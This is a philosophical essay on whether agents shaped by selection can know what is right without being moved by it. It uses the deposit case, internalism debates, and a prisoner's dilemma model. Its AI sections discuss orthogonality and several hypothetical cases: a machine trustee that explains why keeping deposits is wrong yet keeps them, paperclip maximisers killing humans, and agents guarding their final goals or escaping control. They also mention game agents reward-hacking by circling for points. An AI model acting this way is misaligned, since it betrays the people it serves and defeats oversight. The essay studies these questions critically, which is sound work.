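# Moral Knowledge Without Moral Motivation in Agents Shaped by Selection

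## The question and the concepts it needs

Moral motivation is the pull people ordinarily feel to act on their own judgments of right and wrong. Someone who thinks she ought to keep a promise usually feels some inclination to keep it, and if she comes to think that helping a stranger matters more, her inclination usually changes with her judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) treats this tracking as the basic phenomenon that philosophers in the area try to explain. They disagree about whether the link between judgment and motive is necessary. Evolutionary theorists ask why the inclination exists, since honest people often lose something by being honest, and whether it would last among agents that compete. Both disputes bear on the possibility of an agent that knows what is right, has no inclination to do it, and does better than its neighbours as a result.

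### The deposit case

In an old example, a man holds property in trust for an owner who has died. The heirs don't know about the property and never will. The trustee could keep it without anyone finding out, but he knows that would be wrong. How, if at all, does that knowledge affect his conduct?

Immanuel Kant (1793) gives the fullest version in *On the Common Saying*, where he includes every consideration he can in favor of keeping the money. The trustee has lost his fortune through no fault of his own, his wife and children are in want, and he is charitable. The heirs are rich, hard-hearted and so wasteful that giving them the money would be like throwing it into the sea. Kant thought that a child of eight or nine, asked about this case, would answer that the trustee may not keep the money and would give no reason except that it is wrong.

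That is a plausible guess about children, and it concerns only what they would judge. Kant admitted that, in experience, people mostly act on selfish principles, and that perhaps nobody has ever done a duty with no other motive mixed in. But he believed that the pure idea of duty moves people more powerfully than any prospect of advantage, and he blamed moral education for almost never having relied on it. So although the child reaches the verdict easily, the expectation that the trustee will act on it depends on an uncertain assumption about what better teaching would achieve.

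Half a century before, David Hume had described nearly the same case, using a loan, in *Justice, whether a natural or artificial virtue?*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. He asked, "What reason or motive have I to restore the money?" Hume argued that the motive can't be self-interest, because honesty would then stop wherever self-interest did. It can't be concern for the public, because the public has no stake in the repayment of a secret loan, yet no moralist thinks the duty lapses. It can't be kindness to the lender either, because the lender may be an enemy or a miser. A civilised person with the right upbringing has a sufficient motive in his regard for honesty itself, but Hume thought that this regard must have come from education and human conventions.

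Cicero reports in *De Finibus* that a Roman knight privately asked Sextus Peducaeus to pass his estate to his widow. Nobody else knew of the request, not even the widow, but Peducaeus went to her and handed everything over. Cicero used the story against the Epicureans, who traced all conduct to pleasure. If his account is accurate, at least one real trustee has acted this way, but a single case doesn't show how common such people are.

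Grant, for the sake of argument, that there are moral truths and that agents can know some of them. The trustee is then not confused or superstitious: keeping the deposit really is wrong, and he knows it. (A reader who doubts that there are such truths can put "sincerely judges" for "knows" and lose less than one might expect.)

### Judgment, knowledge and motivation

A moral judgment is the state of mind of sincerely holding an act to be right, wrong or required. A trustee who privately thinks he must not keep a deposit has made a moral judgment, even if he never says so. A swindler who says the same thing to win a client's confidence may not have made one. Moral knowledge is moral judgment that is both correct and well grounded. If the trustee believes that keeping the deposit is wrong only because a fortune-teller told him so, his judgment is correct, but he doesn't know that keeping it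 is wrong.

Moral motivation is an inclination, however slight, to do what one judges right. A trustee who lies awake worrying about the heirs but still spends their money has some moral motivation, though not enough to stop the spending. Conduct is therefore a poor guide to motive, and a trustee who returns the deposit may do so only from fear of rumours.

Motivational internalism is the view that moral judgment is necessarily connected to moral motivation. *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism* (Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues 2011) gives the simple version roughly as the claim that, necessarily, if a person judges that she morally ought to do something, she has at least some motivation to do it. On this view, a trustee who feels no inclination at all to return the deposit has not really judged that he ought to, even if he tells himself he has.

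Internalists differ about where the motivation comes from. Strong internalists hold that the judgment motivates without any separate desire, so the mere thought that the goods belong to the heirs starts the trustee looking for them. Weak internalists hold only that judgment and motivation necessarily go together. Björklund and colleagues report an analogy from the philosopher Jon Tresan that shows how this could be. Every planet orbits a star because we don't call a thing a planet unless it does, not because its inner nature forces it to. In the same way, the trustee's belief that keeping the goods is wrong might be an ordinary belief with no motivating force of its own, which counts as a *moral* judgment only because some motive accompanies it. Neither camp holds that the motive must prevail over others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contemporary philosophers uniformly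 reject the idea that grasping a moral requirement brings an overriding motive with it.

Depression and exhaustion are problems for simple internalism. A severely depressed trustee might see clearly that he ought to return the deposit and feel no motivation to do so. Conditional internalists therefore claim only that the judgment brings motivation if the person is in condition C. Some take C to be psychological normality, which the depressed trustee lacks, so he is not a counterexample. Others take it to be practical rationality, so a trustee who makes the judgment and stays unmoved is irrational. A further group takes it to be moral perceptiveness, and for them the unmoved trustee hasn't fully seen what is wrong with keeping the money. The danger is that C ends up meaning little more than "in a state to be motivated", which would make the thesis trivially true.

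Motivational externalists deny that moral judgment necessarily motivates. On their view, an honest trustee has the judgment plus something else, perhaps a standing wish to do right. Someone without that wish, whom philosophers call an amoralist, could make the same judgment without being moved to act on it. Externalists can still allow that the wish is very common and rests on deep features of human nature.

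Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. A realist can say that keeping the deposit would be wrong even if the whole town, including the heirs, approved of it. Realists can be internalists or externalists. J. L. Mackie supposed that objective values, if there were any, would have to motivate anyone who knew them, but a realist need not accept that.

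Moral motives also differ in what they aim at. To be moved *de re* is to want the particular things that are in fact right, and to be moved *de dicto* is to want to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. Forethought's essay *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives the example of Alice, who wants to help the poor or support a friend and believes that this is best. If she learns that something else is best and carries on as before, her motive was only *de re*. Likewise, a trustee might return the deposit out of fondness for the dead owner. If he learned that the owner had stolen it, he would still give it to the heirs out of fondness, but he would return it to the victim of the theft if he wanted to do right as such.

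The philosopher Michael Smith thinks that a good person cares non-derivatively about things like justice and the welfare of loved ones, and that caring only about doing right as such would be a kind of fetish. Externalists sensibly reply that one person can have both motives. The difference between them matters when agents compete. It is fairly easy to see how fondness for friends could help a competing agent, but harder to see the use of an open-ended wish to do whatever morality turns out to require, since morality could require anything.

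### Selection

Selection happens wherever three conditions hold. Agents differ from one another (variation). Something carries the differences forward, such as genes, imitation, a firm's habits, or a designer who keeps one version of a machine and drops another (retention). Some variants leave more copies or last longer because of how they differ (differential success). These variants become more common, whether or not anybody intends it. A variant's fitness is its expected success in this sense.

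Imagine a town with many trustees. Some return deposits that nobody could trace, and others keep them. Apprentices pick up their masters' habits, and richer masters take on more apprentices. If keeping deposits makes a master richer, more of the next generation of trustees will keep them. If apprentices ignored their masters' habits, the practice would not spread, however profitable it was.

"More common" doesn't mean "better". Forethought points out that some values might spread because the people who hold them save more or have more children, and that these people could be sincere, patient and completely misguided.

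Why a trait spread is also a separate question from how it works in the agent that has it. Parental affection presumably spread because children with affectionate parents survived more often, but a parent at a sickbed isn't thinking about descendants, even unconsciously. Hume kept the two questions apart in the case of the loan. The civilised borrower is moved by his regard for honesty, and he has that regard because of the conventions he grew up under. So honesty may have spread because honest people attracted more business, and may still work in each of them as plain revulsion at cheating. But however sincere the motive is, honesty may dwindle if it stops being an advantage.

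### The deposit case as a game

*A Credit Market a La David Hume* (Yaari 2001) treats a loan as a simple interaction in a credit market, and the deposit case can be treated similarly. Suppose two strangers each hold an item that belongs to the other. They will never meet again, and nobody can trace what either does. Each item is worth 4 to its owner and 2 to anyone else, who would have to sell it quietly at half its value. Cooperating means returning the item, and defecting means keeping it.

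| | The other returns | The other keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent returns** | 4 each | agent 0, other 6 |
| **Agent keeps** | agent 6, other 0 | 2 each |

If the other returns the agent's property, the agent gets 4 by returning the other's property and 6 by keeping it. If the other keeps the agent's property, the agent gets 0 by returning and 2 by keeping. The agent gets 2 more by keeping either way, so it does not need to guess what the other will do. If both reason this way, each gets 2, but each would have gotten 4 if both had been honest. Game theorists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma.

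Kant discussed an earlier version of the deposit case in *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788). The owner has died and left no written record, and the holder considers the principle of enriching himself by every safe means. Kant argued that this principle would destroy itself as a universal law, because nobody would leave deposits any more. His objection is that the practice would vanish, not that people would be poorer, but the table contains a similar result, since each player gets 4 if everyone returns and 2 if everyone keeps. However, no single holder in an anonymous meeting can choose between those two outcomes. He controls only his own choice, and his payoff is 2 higher if he keeps the deposit.

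In a population, the advantage of keeping deposits compounds over generations. Suppose a fraction *x* of agents return deposits, the rest keep them, and agents meet at random. A returner's expected payoff is 4*x*, and a keeper's is 6*x* + 2(1 − *x*) = 4*x* + 2. Keepers are 2 ahead whatever the mix, although the average payoff, 2 + 2*x*, falls as they multiply. If half the agents start as returners and each type leaves copies in proportion to its payoff, the returners' share drops to 1/3, then 1/6, then 1/21 over three generations.

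All this holds when agents meet once, anonymously and at random. Their payoffs would be different if they met again, or if they could tell whether another agent had a conscience before handing anything over.

The payoffs measure what agents end up with, which is what selection acts on, not what agents want. An honest trustee may well prefer a payoff of 0 with a clean conscience to a payoff of 6 that includes someone else's property, without miscalculating. The table also has no separate payoff for knowing that keeping is wrong, so this knowledge can affect the payoffs only by changing what the agent does.

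### Four questions that are easy to confuse

The deposit case raises at least four questions, and an answer to one often passes for an answer to another.

1. Must a moral judgment motivate the person who makes it?
2. Does a moral truth give every agent a reason to act on it?
3. Does selection preserve moral motivation?
4. Does selection preserve moral knowledge?

The most common mistake is to confuse having a reason to act with being motivated to act. Björklund and colleagues warn against conflating the thesis that judgment motivates with the thesis that an obligation entails a reason. The trustee who feels no motivation to return the deposit may still have a reason to return it, just as a patient can have a reason to take a medicine she doesn't want to take. But reasons internalism holds that a person has a reason to act only if the act connects with something that could motivate him. If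 that is true, the trustee may have no reason. Philosophers can debate whether he has one without learning how many such trustees there will be in a hundred generations, because that depends on variation, retention and differential success.

Selection could also affect moral motivation and moral knowledge differently. A population might stay motivated to do what is right but lose its knowledge of what that is, or it might keep the knowledge and lose the motivation. In the second case, though, agents would mainly find it useful to know what *others* consider wrong, to predict who will be angry, and that is not knowledge of what is wrong.

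The questions are connected at one point. If simple internalism is true, an agent that has lost every inclination to return deposits has also lost the judgment that it ought to, and so the knowledge. If externalism is true, the agent can keep the knowledge without the motive. Forethought sees a risk on either view. If moral beliefs necessarily motivate people, people may prefer not to acquire the inconvenient ones. If they don't, a whole society could come to agree on the moral truth without changing how it acts. The essay's examples, offered only as a "maybe", are people who would rather not hear the lecture about giving to charity and people who accept that they ought to give but don't.

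## The amoralist, and what internalism would guarantee

Suppose the trustee keeps the deposit without guilt. When a friend raises it in private, he sincerely agrees that the money belongs to the heirs and that keeping it is wrong. He just doesn't care, though he isn't ill, exhausted or desperate. If simple internalism is true, this description is incoherent.

David Brink argued in *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989) that an amoralist is conceivable. His amoralist regards certain demands as moral demands, not merely as what her society calls moral, and remains unmoved. If internalism were true, she would be impossible in the way a married bachelor is. Nothing about her seems impossible, so Brink concludes that internalism is false. His argument doesn't require that any amoralists exist, since internalists claim that there *couldn't* be one.

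Bromwich, in *Motivational Internalism and the Challenge of Amoralism*, mentions a bully who accepts that he shouldn't taunt a classmate, and two co-workers who start an affair they believe to be wrong. An internalist can say that these people feel some pull towards doing right, but that a stronger desire outweighs it. Bromwich takes a case that is harder for an internalist to explain from Sigrún Svavarsdóttir. Patrick could help a politically persecuted stranger at almost no cost or risk. A woman who has risked her own position to help someone similar tells him that he is morally obligated to do the same. He readily agrees, but says that he can't be bothered, and later shows no regret.

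### Whether the amoralist really judges

R. M. Hare replied that amoralists use moral words in "inverted commas". When the indifferent trustee says "I ought to return it", he means something like "returning it is what people here call obligatory". This is an ordinary way of talking. An atheist can say that eating meat on a Friday is a sin, and a tourist can say that some gesture is rude, without either of them adopting the standard. A trustee who talks like this has a true belief about the town's opinions but makes no moral judgment of his own, so he isn't a counterexample to internalism.

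Externalists answer that Hare has replaced Brink's amoralist with someone else. We can see the difference more clearly by supposing that everyone in town thinks unclaimed deposits belong to whoever holds them. The trustee thinks the whole town is wrong and argues well against his neighbours, but he keeps the money. He can't be reporting local opinion, because he rejects it. Hare could say that the trustee is reporting Kant's opinion instead, but in this case the main reason to interpret him that way is a prior belief in internalism.

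Bromwich tries to avoid that complaint. Externalists treat the amoralist's skill with moral words as evidence that she understands them, but Bromwich borrows a case from Tyler Burge to show that skill isn't enough. Albert picks out sofas as reliably as anyone but doesn't understand what a sofa is. He has come to believe that sofas are works of art or religious objects, that most of them would collapse under a sitter, and that many people's memories of sitting on them are delusions. An amoralist might likewise apply "wrong" correctly and lack the concept, and the example doesn't presuppose internalism. Bromwich claims only that an amoralist's fluency doesn't rule this out.

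Albert, though, says odd things as soon as he talks about sofas. Patrick could talk about obligation all day without saying anything odd, and the only strange thing about him is what he fails to do. Bromwich answers that internalists may have independent grounds for counting that failure as a failure of judgment. Some of them are noncognitivists, who think a moral judgment is an attitude more like a desire than a belief. If they are right, a person without the attitude hasn't made the judgment. That seems fair, but it means we have to know what moral judgments are before we can tell whether Patrick makes any, so his case can't settle the matter for either side.

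Svavarsdóttir thinks the burden of proof still lies with internalists, because they must rule out in advance the reasonable explanation that Patrick means what he says and doesn't care. Bromwich responds with Patrick's twin sister Patricia, who hears the same appeal, agrees and helps. Bromwich argues that this time externalists are the ones ruling out an explanation, because they can't accept that the judgment necessarily moved Patricia. I doubt the two cases are parallel, since an externalist can accept that Patricia's judgment moved her. He denies that it would have moved everyone who made it, and Patricia's case alone is no evidence about that.

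Conditional internalists concede that a sincere moral judgment can fail to motivate. Michael Smith, for whom condition C is practical rationality, can accept that a depressed trustee judges sincerely, but he thinks amoralists try to make moral judgments and fail. Externalists can reply that Patrick seems neither depressed nor weak-willed, and that calling him irrational merely because he is unmoved assumes what Smith needs to show. Bromwich, who wants to defend internalism, objects that once internalists admit that sincere judgments can fail to motivate, their view is very hard to tell apart from externalism. The view still has content if "irrational" means more than "unmoved". Even then, it assures us that a particular agent will be moved only if we know that the agent is rational in the required sense.

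### Very capable agents

That qualification matters a great deal if the agent is a powerful machine. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposed the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, such as counting the grains of sand on Boracay or maximising the number of paperclips. The "more or less" allows for a few exceptions. For example, a very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent agent with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about which agents are possible and leaves open which ones people are likely to build.

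The Humean theory of motivation would support the thesis, because if beliefs never move anyone without a desire, an agent can't acquire new final goals just by learning. But Bostrom thinks the thesis could be true even if the Humean theory is false. An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override whatever its beliefs incline it to do. It might be highly intelligent without having the beliefs that motivate by themselves. Or engineers might build a system so alien that nothing in it corresponds to beliefs and desires, but that still steers very effectively towards some goal.

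Bostrom then supposes that there are objective moral facts, and that anyone who fully comprehends them is necessarily motivated to comply. Even so, he argues, an agent could plan superbly but lack some faculty that full comprehension requires. He compares this agent to a character of Derek Parfit's who cares about his future pains in the normal way unless they will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit considers this irrational, but the man might still be an excellent planner.

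This defence works because Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly. It says much less about an agent that surpasses people at everything, moral understanding included. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2019), in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, considered moral realism as one of several possible weaknesses in Bostrom's position, and he restated the point in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). In steps, the argument runs:

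1. There are objective moral truths.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what they are. A superintelligence, meaning an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest, would therefore know them.
3. Internalism is true, so whoever knows the moral truth is moved to act on it.
4. A superintelligence would therefore be moved to act morally, whatever goal its builders gave it.

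Häggström calls the combination of realism, knowability and internalism the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts that it is true, and he does not think people would be safe even if it were. If the correct morality required agents to maximise pleasure minus suffering, a superintelligence might have moral reasons to convert all available matter, including human brains, into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently.

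Häggström also needs a version of internalism that compels the agent to act morally, which is more than internalists usually claim. A machine with a faint inclination to spare humanity and a much stronger one to make paperclips would satisfy ordinary internalism and still make paperclips. Even if each premise has respectable support, few people hold them all, partly because moral realists are more likely than other philosophers to be externalists.

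### Dung's reply

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), Leonard Dung sets most of these difficulties aside by granting a strong, unconditional internalism for the sake of argument. He still rejects the conclusion.

His reason is that internalism is a conceptual claim about when someone counts as having made a moral judgment, not an empirical hypothesis about what such judgments cause. Imagine a professor of moral philosophy who writes excellent papers, gives her friends sound ethical advice and feels no inclination to behave morally. Strong internalists don't usually deny that she could exist, but they do deny that she genuinely judges that she ought to do things. On their account, she uses the words without meaning them or lacks the relevant concepts. They say this because she lacks the motive, which greater intelligence wouldn't give her.

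A superintelligence might say that killing is wrong and then, without hesitation, turn all humans into paperclips. Strong internalism allows this scenario and implies only that the machine's statement was not a sincere moral judgment. Dung remarks that "this is not comforting". Jon Tresan's comparison with planets applies here, since the definition of a planet requires an orbit but doesn't put any rock into one.

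A defender of the argument could object that Dung has given up step 2, because the superintelligence was supposed to *know* the moral truth, and a machine that only recites it doesn't. That's correct, but it doesn't help the argument much. If knowing the moral truth requires caring about it, then surpassing humans in every domain includes surpassing them in moral concern, and superintelligences are moral by definition. A machine that beats people at physics, strategy, persuasion and ethics exams, but cares about none of the answers, would then not count as a superintelligence, though it would be just as dangerous.

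The deposit case shows that the description matters little. Suppose the town replaces its trustees with a machine whose final goal is to increase the balance of its own account. The machine identifies the heirs correctly, explains why keeping their property would be wrong, and handles difficult cases better than any judge, but it keeps every deposit that nobody can trace.

| View | Does the machine judge that it ought to return the deposit? | What does it do? |
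|---|---|---|
| Strong internalism | No, because it has no inclination to return it | Keeps it |
| Conditional internalism | Perhaps, if it is irrational or otherwise outside condition C | Keeps it |
| Externalism | Yes, provided it has the concepts and is sincere | Keeps it |

A strong internalist and an externalist who both know the machine's goal will predict that it keeps the heirs' money and goes on giving correct answers. They would also recommend much the same repair. The externalist would add a desire to do right, while the internalist would try to turn the machine's verdicts into genuine judgments, which involves giving it an inclination to act on them. The dispute makes no difference to selection either, because the machine's payoff is the same under both descriptions. The two do disagree about whether the machine *knows* that keeping the deposit is wrong, which matters if one cares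 about moral knowledge for its own sake.

Dung's reply works against internalists who think that a state without motivation just isn't what we call a moral judgment. It works less well against someone who thinks that moral understanding is a distinct mental achievement that *produces* motivation. On that view, a machine with the understanding would acquire the motive, whatever we called its state. But defenders of the view then need to explain what the understanding consists in, apart from the motive, and why a very intelligent machine couldn't lack it.

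In *Machines and Moral Judgment*, Jacob Sparks thinks that making a moral judgment involves stepping back from one's inclinations and asking whether it would be good to act on them. An agent that simply maximises a specified reward seems unable to do this, as does a system that has learned to predict human moral verdicts. If Sparks is right, the machine trustee fails to judge because it lacks this ability, and the lack could show up elsewhere in its conduct.

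### Whether one can learn everything except morality

Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that the usual case for fearing superintelligence uses two notions of intelligence. They say an agent able to escape human control would need general intelligence, which in humans includes the ability to reflect on goals and revise them. But they think the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the skill of reaching a goal that the agent doesn't question.

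Müller and Cannon illustrate this with a hugely improved version of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. People who believe in the danger accept that it could work out that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet they apparently don't expect it to conclude that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary.

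Häggström replies that a thought can be accessible in the sense that the program can consider it, or in the sense that the program can accept it. The program can certainly consider whether killing everyone is bad, but whether it will accept that killing everyone is bad depends on what "bad" means. If "bad" means "leads to fewer Go victories", the claim is false, other things being equal, and intelligence makes false claims harder to believe. If "bad" means "reduces the balance of pleasure over suffering", the program can agree and kill everyone anyway, because it doesn't care about that balance.

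Reflection doesn't obviously help either, because the program would have to judge any other goal by its present one. In a summary for general readers, Dung gives the example of someone who wants his football team to win. He has a reason to keep that wish, since without it he might join the other side. Häggström allows exceptions when the change of goal is part of a bargain. A paperclip maximiser might agree to care about ecosystems instead if a stronger machine offered it a permanent mountain of paperclips for switching and threatened to destroy it for refusing.

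People do revise their deepest aims, though, and someone who had grown up wanting only to count sand could presumably come to wonder why. Dung suggests that human final goals may really be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people don't revise, or that humans may differ from machines in this respect. The first explanation seems doubtful, since some people go on hunger strike. Häggström concedes a deeper problem, which is that his argument that a paperclip maximiser would stay one is somewhat circular. It assumes that stable final goals of this kind are possible, which would be false if the Tall Order were true.

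Still, Müller and Cannon need more than the *ability* to reflect. The agent would have to reflect on its final goals, reach the moral truth, and then gain a motive that its old goals didn't provide. This last step amounts to internalism again, now as a causal claim. Müller and Cannon recognise that someone might assume moral insight without moral motivation, and they reply that this assumption needs a defence, but the amoralist is at least a start on one.

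Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, gives a reason to expect the motive to come with the ability. He suggests that there may be a "root connection" between learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethically relevant features of a situation. If so, it would be hard to remove ethical responsiveness from a generally intelligent system without seriously damaging the rest of its intelligence.

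Railton's evidence comes largely from child development. An infant can't predict the people around her without representing their goals and beliefs as distinct from her own, and the same representations let her recognise harm and unfairness. Three- and four-year-olds will resist rules from adults in authority if they think the rules are unfair or unduly harmful. Learning also takes trust, because a child who relied on no one without proof of their reliability would miss the experiences that could provide it. Railton adds that language survives only because enough people use it sincerely, and that psychopaths tend to have wider deficits in attention and foresight.

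These findings make it plausible that a capable learner will detect what matters ethically, but they are weaker evidence that it will care. Children who learn this way do come to care, but on Railton's own account they start with a disposition to cooperate, and toddlers help strangers without any promise of reward. A machine might build equally good models of people without that disposition. Dung makes a similar distinction and points out that Railton claims only that morality would come with intelligence by default, not that it must.

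Dung says that an objection like Railton's must show that an agent needs particular final goals to have, or learn, certain abilities. He sees some evidence against this in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its behaviour. Engineers can train systems to excel at maximising almost any reward, and some game-playing systems have learned to move endlessly in circles because that collected more points than playing properly. He leaves open whether a similarly wide variety of rewards could produce competence across complex real-world tasks. Railton's case would succeed if they couldn't, if agents that cooperated only when it benefited them turned out to be markedly worse learners, and if the moral motive remained necessary after learning. Without that last condition, an agent could acquire its abilities as a sincere cooperator and lose its scruples later.

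Railton admits that manipulative people can be quite intelligent and do well by exploiting others, but points out that exploiting a community of inquirers is different from building and sustaining one. A group of self-driving cars that pooled their data would learn more than cars that each used their own data to gain an edge. He also reports that no known human community consists mostly of people who play trust games exploitatively. This is a good argument that groups need cooperators, but it doesn't show that every member has to be one. In the town of trustees, a keeper can learn the whole business from an honest master, and he comes out ahead as long as there are honest masters to learn from.

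## Can a moral belief move an agent without a desire?

An apprentice trustee who keeps deposits for himself may believe everything about the heirs that his honest master believes. The natural explanation for their different conduct is that the master wants something the apprentice doesn't, such as to do right or to see people get what belongs to them. According to the Humean theory of motivation, this is the only possible kind of explanation, because no belief moves anyone without a desire. Anti-Humeans think that a moral belief can move a person by itself, or can give him a new desire that doesn't depend on an old one, so they have to explain what went wrong with the apprentice.

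People often do their duty reluctantly, which seems to count against the Humean theory. David Lewis discussed an example in *Desire as belief* (1999, first published in 1988). A philosophy department has to choose between Neiss, your affable and fair-minded old friend, and Meane, who is quite the opposite but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that hiring him would be good. Lewis, a Humean, replied that you also desire to hire the best candidate. This desire is "cold", without any enthusiasm, but Humeans never claimed that only warm desires can move us.

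This reply makes the Humean theory hard to refute with examples, since a Humean can attribute a cold desire to anyone who acts. For the same reason, examples can't do much to support the theory, so Humeans need an argument that action requires a desire.

### Direction of fit

The usual argument starts from a story by Elizabeth Anscombe, which Sobel and Copp (2001) retell in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and records what he buys. If the man's purchases don't match his list, he has made a mistake in his shopping. If they don't match the detective's record, the mistake is in the record. A belief is like the record, because we should correct it when it doesn't fit the world. A desire is like the list, because we try to change the world to fit it.

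Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, made this more precise. Roughly, a belief that something is so tends to disappear when the person perceives that it isn't, while a desire tends to persist and disposes the person to bring the thing about. If the trustee believes that the heirs have the money and then sees it in his own safe, he stops believing it. If he wants the heirs to have the money and sees it in his safe, he still wants them to have it, and he looks for the key. The argument then runs:

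1. A person who has a motivating reason, meaning a state of mind that can explain an action, has a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world must fit.
3. Only a desire is a state of that kind.
4. So every motivating reason includes a desire.

A belief is necessary too, because a trustee who wants the heirs to have their money won't post it unless he believes it will reach them.

Anti-Humeans object that acting on a moral belief doesn't feel like this. Russ Shafer-Landau points out that if you ask someone why he resisted a strong temptation, he will say he believed giving in was wrong, without mentioning a desire. Smith answers that the desire works in the background, a reply he first gave with Philip Pettit in 1990 and repeats in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024). A person who wants to help those in need thinks about the needy man in front of her, and her desire explains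 why that thought moves her. This seems plausible, since people who jump out of the way of a bus rarely think about their desire to stay alive.

Sobel and Copp instead object to Smith's definitions of belief and desire. Smith holds that a belief tends to disappear when the person has a perception that contradicts it, while a desire tends to last. But an experienced driver who sees what look like puddles on a hot road still believes that the road is dry. A perception therefore removes a belief only if the person trusts the perception, and to trust it is to believe what it shows. Smith would then be using belief to define belief. Some desires also disappear when his definition implies that they should last. For example, Sue stops rooting for the 49ers when they start losing.

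Humeans need more than a rough contrast between belief and desire, like the one between a detective's notes and a shopping list, because step 3 has to rule out that a moral belief is *also* a state the world must fit. *The Motivating Power of the A Priori Obvious* (2018) raises this problem by asking why believing that I must achieve some goal doesn't already amount to having that goal.

### How a belief might be enough

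In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel accepted that anyone who acts intentionally wants to do what they do. But he distinguished desires that simply come over us, such as hunger, from "motivated" desires, which we arrive at for reasons. A trustee who sees that the property belongs to the heirs may come to want to find them. He wants this because he recognised a reason to find them, so the desire needn't come from an earlier one.

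Humeans will ask why the apprentice, who recognises the same thing, doesn't come to want it. They make the same point about famine relief, where some people who think that giving is a duty write a cheque to Oxfam and others feel no inclination to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, anti-Humeans reply that such people differ in their other beliefs or have competing motives. That probably explains many cases, but not an apprentice who has the same beliefs and feels no pull at all. Nagel's defenders have to say that the apprentice is failing to respond to a reason, and so is making a mistake in his thinking.

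John McDowell located the mistake in how a person sees the situation. On his view, a virtuous person has correct moral opinions and also a conception of the situation, shaped by a broad understanding of how to live, that nobody could fully share without being moved. An honest trustee might not see an unclaimed box of money as an opportunity at all. The apprentice agrees with him that keeping it is wrong but still sees it as an opportunity.

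Smith objected that weak-willed people can fully appreciate the facts that used to move them and still not be moved. McDowell's defenders will deny that these people appreciate the facts fully. This can't be settled if the missing motive is the only sign that their appreciation is impaired. But McDowell's account may also imply that people who lose their moral motivation become worse at noticing when someone is embarrassed or afraid. Evidence that they do would support him, and evidence that they notice just as much as before would support Smith.

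The third option is a single state that is both a belief and a desire, which philosophers call a "besire". Smith argued that besires are incoherent because the same perception would have to both eliminate the state and leave it in place. Bromwich (2009), in *Clearing conceptual space for cognitivist motivational internalism*, replies that the belief and desire roles involve different contents. Someone who believes that adultery is wrong will drop the belief if she finds a decisive reason to think it false, but the belief disposes her to be faithful, not to make it true that adultery is wrong. The same point appears in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, where the example is the belief that racism is wrong and the accompanying desire is that there be less racism. According to the notes, Smith is left with an argument from simplicity, that besires don't explain anything that ordinary beliefs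 and desires can't.

Smith also uses the depressed trustee to argue against besires, since he thinks the trustee has lost the motive but kept the belief. Bromwich answers that Smith merely asserts this. Depressed people *say* they still hold their moral beliefs, but clinical studies find that depression also distorts thinking, so their judgment may be damaged too. This is a fair criticism, but a tendency to see oneself and one's future too bleakly is very different from no longer believing that one ought to return a deposit, and Smith needs only one person who loses the motive and keeps the belief.

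Bromwich goes further and argues that all beliefs can motivate, not only moral ones. In one example, Margot supposedly believes that flatback turtles are endangered, but she shakes her head when a colleague asks whether she knew it, and she is surprised to hear that any marine turtle is at risk. She has no wish to deceive anyone, so it is hard to credit her with the belief. That seems right, but a Humean can say that people usually nod because they want to answer truthfully. The example shows that belief affects thought and expectation, but leaves open whether belief alone would produce a nod.

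### Caring about what is right

Externalists who accept the Humean theory have to say which desire connects moral judgments to conduct. Smith argues they have no good answer. Lillehammer (1997), in *Smith on Moral Fetishism*, sets out the argument with a voter who has always supported the libertarians. A friend convinces her that this is wrong, and she becomes motivated to vote for the social democrats. The motives of good and strong-willed people reliably change in this way. Her old desire to vote libertarian can't explain the new motive, so it seems she must have had a *de dicto* desire all along to do what is right, whatever that turned out to be.

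Smith calls this desire a fetish. He compares the voter to a man who saves his wife rather than a stranger, but only because he has concluded that saving her is right. Smith avoids the problem by holding that the judgment itself gives a practically rational person the new desire.

Lillehammer points out that the man with the drowning wife hasn't changed his mind about anything, so his case tells us little about people who have. He also gives cases in which a *de dicto* desire seems admirable. A woman who is temporarily tired of her husband and doesn't care about his feelings meets someone charming at a party, but she stays faithful because she thinks an affair would be wrong. A father discovers that his son is a murderer and reports him to the police, knowing the son will be executed. It would be strange to insist that a good father should want *directly* to send his son to his death.

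Sigrún Svavarsdóttir defends something close to the view that Smith rejects. She thinks good people have a desire to be moral, which includes concern for what is fair, honest and kind. This desire leads them from judging that they ought to help someone to wanting to help, though they needn't be thinking about morality at the time. The desire to help can then become independent of the desire to be moral. David Copp thinks externalists may not even need a general desire to be moral. In *Belief, reason, and motivation* (1997), he suggests that a good person could simply be disposed to want whatever she comes to believe is right.

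R. Jay Wallace worried that if moral motivation rests on a contingent desire, morality might be a collective fetish, in which people care a great deal about something that doesn't deserve it. Svavarsdóttir (2001), in *Author Replies to Critics*, agrees that her account leaves this possibility open, but says we shouldn't expect a theory of what moves people to establish whether they are right to be moved by it. This is a good answer, since a theory can explain hunger without identifying which foods are good for us.

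### Lewis's four worlds

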